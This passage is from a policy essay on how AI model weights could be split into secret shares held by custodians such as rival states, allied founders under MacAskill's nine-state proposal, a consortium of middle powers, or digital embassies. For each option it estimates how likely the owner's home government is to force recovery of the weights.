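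The owner could use two rivals and let either one supply the last share. Neither rival could then block recovery alone, and if the two decide independently, the home government's chance rises only to 0.0054. But an American owner would probably have to choose China and Russia, which might refuse together. Sanctions would also make it very hard to contract with a Russian custodian.

A custodian in a friendly state can provide much of the protection that a rival would. Suppose that the common pressure doesn't affect the third custodian's state, perhaps because it doesn't need American chips, and that this custodian yields with probability 0.2, as the other two do without that pressure. If all three shares are required, the home government's chance of obtaining them is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.027. This achieves about three quarters of the reduction that the rival provided, without giving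 an enemy a share. The friendly custodian can still block recovery, but it has less reason to than a rival does.

The rival's 0.02 is also the most doubtful number, because a rival might sell its share if offered enough. If the probability that it sells during the common pressure is above about 0.26, the friendly custodian gives better protection.

### MacAskill's nine founding states

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes distributing parts of encrypted weights among nine founding states, if this is technically feasible. He describes the proposal's details as almost certainly wrong in places. Because the founders are all democracies friendly to the United States, the proposal is a useful test of whether allies can restrain the home government without a rival.

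MacAskill chooses the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as founders because they form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and so already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. He adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to the supply chain for AI chips, which gives them power over AI development. He admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get some international control.

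He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder. China could still join as an ordinary member, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. Ordinary member states would receive profits and votes in proportion to their investment, but only founders would hold parts of the weights.

The Five Eyes were chosen because they already share secrets, but this is a weakness here because it makes them more likely to act together. Decryption requires six founders, so if the five cooperate, they need only one of the four chip states. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of those four would yield to American pressure with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least one yields is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Even if each yields with probability 0.05, the chance is 19%.

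The founders could reduce the risk by requiring every quorum to include at least two chip states. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, only four break this rule, each consisting of the Five Eyes and one chip state. But ruling out those four cuts the risk in the first example from 59% to 18%.

Ordinary secret sharing can enforce the rule if the project encrypts the weights twice, splitting the first key among all nine founders with a threshold of six and the second among the chip states with a threshold of two. But any three chip states could then block decryption, whereas the original rule requires four founders to refuse. Raising the original threshold to seven instead would reduce the risk just as much, but would let any three founders block decryption, including three members of the Five Eyes.

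Adding China as a tenth founder would barely change the Five Eyes' chance of collecting enough parts to decrypt the model. Two-thirds of ten rounds up to seven, so they would need two parts besides their own. If each chip state has a 20% chance of yielding its part and China has a 2% chance, the Five Eyes have a 19% chance of getting two. With nine founders and a threshold of seven, the chance is 18%. China's refusal makes little difference because the others don't need its part. If decryption required China's part, China could block access to the project's model, which Washington would be even less likely to accept.

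The voting rules give the United States a great deal of power as well. It would hold 52% of the equity, which determines votes, while the other eight founders would share 15%. Major decisions, including the release of weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits the second requirement and the split weights. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but couldn't vote. If they bought the full 23% and their stakes didn't count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the treaty's two-thirds threshold alone. The treaty itself would therefore need to require the founders' agreement.

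MacAskill's model for these rules is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to win some European support. For some of these, such as budgets and contracts, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then overrule the Europeans with their support.

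The six founders most likely to decrypt the weights together might include those same four countries. An owner or coalition should be wary of any rule that lowers the threshold after a delay, because the home government could just wait. But Intelsat offers some encouragement, because the United States had agreed in advance to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%. However, MacAskill and Hadshar note that the members took most early decisions unanimously, so the voting rules had few serious tests. Votes on satellites are also weak evidence of whether a state would hold on to a physical share when Washington demanded it.

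The chip states have some means of resisting. MacAskill suggests that countries seeking a place in the project could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, and they could later make the same threat to defend their refusal. But Japan, South Korea and Germany host large American forces and rely on them for protection. Washington could pressure all three at once, and if even one gave way, that would complete the quorum under MacAskill's rule.

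### A consortium of middle powers

Middle powers could hold the shares without the United States, for example with five of them using a 3-of-5 scheme. If each yielded with probability 0.2 and they faced no common pressure, the home government would get at least three shares with probability 5.8%. A 10% chance of pressure that made them all yield would raise this to 15%.

The consortium would help most by making that pressure less likely. If its members agreed to respond together whenever Washington punished one of them, and this cut the chance of common pressure to 2%, the home government's chance would fall to 7.7%. MacAskill similarly recommends that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, because together they would have more bargaining power and could act as a stronger check. But the promise to respond together has to be believable, and a member whose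 own exports are safe may not want a trade war over an American company's weights.

Any three of the five consortium members could also rebuild the model for themselves, without asking the owner or the United States. The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 might give them a reason to.

The owner could keep a share of its own and make recovery require that share as well as three members' shares. The consortium could then no longer take the model, and a home government that seized the owner's share would still need three others. But the home government could make the model unrecoverable for everyone by destroying the owner's share. The limit on arrangements applies here too. The members and the owner together hold all the shares, so the owner has to accept either the risk that the members recover the model without it or the risk that losing its own share makes the model unrecoverable.

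The members might instead train their own model, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker. If several states owned the model jointly, no single home government would have legal power over the owner. That would solve the original problem for that model, but it wouldn't help an American company protect an existing one. The members would also need a lot of computing power, most of which the United States and China control.

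### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country agrees to treat another state's data somewhat like that state's diplomatic premises. Estonia made such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and keeps copies of important state databases there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Estonia, which borders Russia, wanted its government to be able to keep working if it lost control of its territory.

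This arrangement separates the place where the data is stored from the law that governs it, which looks promising for an owner that wants shares spread around the world. But it extends the guest state's legal reach into the host country, so the choice of guest matters most:

| Where the share might be | Who could order its release | Who could still seize or destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vault in Switzerland | Switzerland | Switzerland |
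| American digital embassy in Luxembourg | United States | Luxembourg |
| Swiss digital embassy in Singapore | Switzerland | Singapore |
| Emirati digital embassy in Switzerland | United Arab Emirates | Switzerland |

An American digital embassy is worse than an ordinary foreign vault for an American owner that fears its own government. Luxembourg's courts might have questioned an American request, but the embassy agreement would prevent them from doing so. The owner could end up in this position by accident, because some countries have offered similar terms to private customers. For instance, a 2018 Bahraini law lets a foreign customer's data remain subject to the law of the customer's own country, so a share that an American company stored on those terms would still be subject to American law.

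A Swiss digital embassy in Singapore would avoid that problem but wouldn't add an independent custodian if the owner already had a share in Zurich. The Swiss government could order the release of both shares, so they belong in the same set on the owner's list. Switzerland would also have to agree to sponsor the share, since a company can't open an embassy itself.

Digital embassies protect a share from destruction better than they protect it from being given away or seized. An Emirati share stored in Switzerland would be out of range of Iranian missiles, but Sheikh Tahnoun could still give it away. The host country also keeps physical control of the building. Iran's authorities let militants hold the American embassy in Tehran and its staff for more than a year from 1979, in clear breach of diplomatic law, and a host could take a disk far more easily.

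A custody treaty could require both the guest and the host to approve any release, unlike the usual embassy model. If each would yield to Washington with probability 0.2 and they decided independently, the chance that both would yield is 0.04. The second approval would add little protection if the same American threat moved both governments, so the owner would do best with a guest and a host that depend on different countries for their security and chips. Requiring both approvals would also let either government keep the share from its owner.
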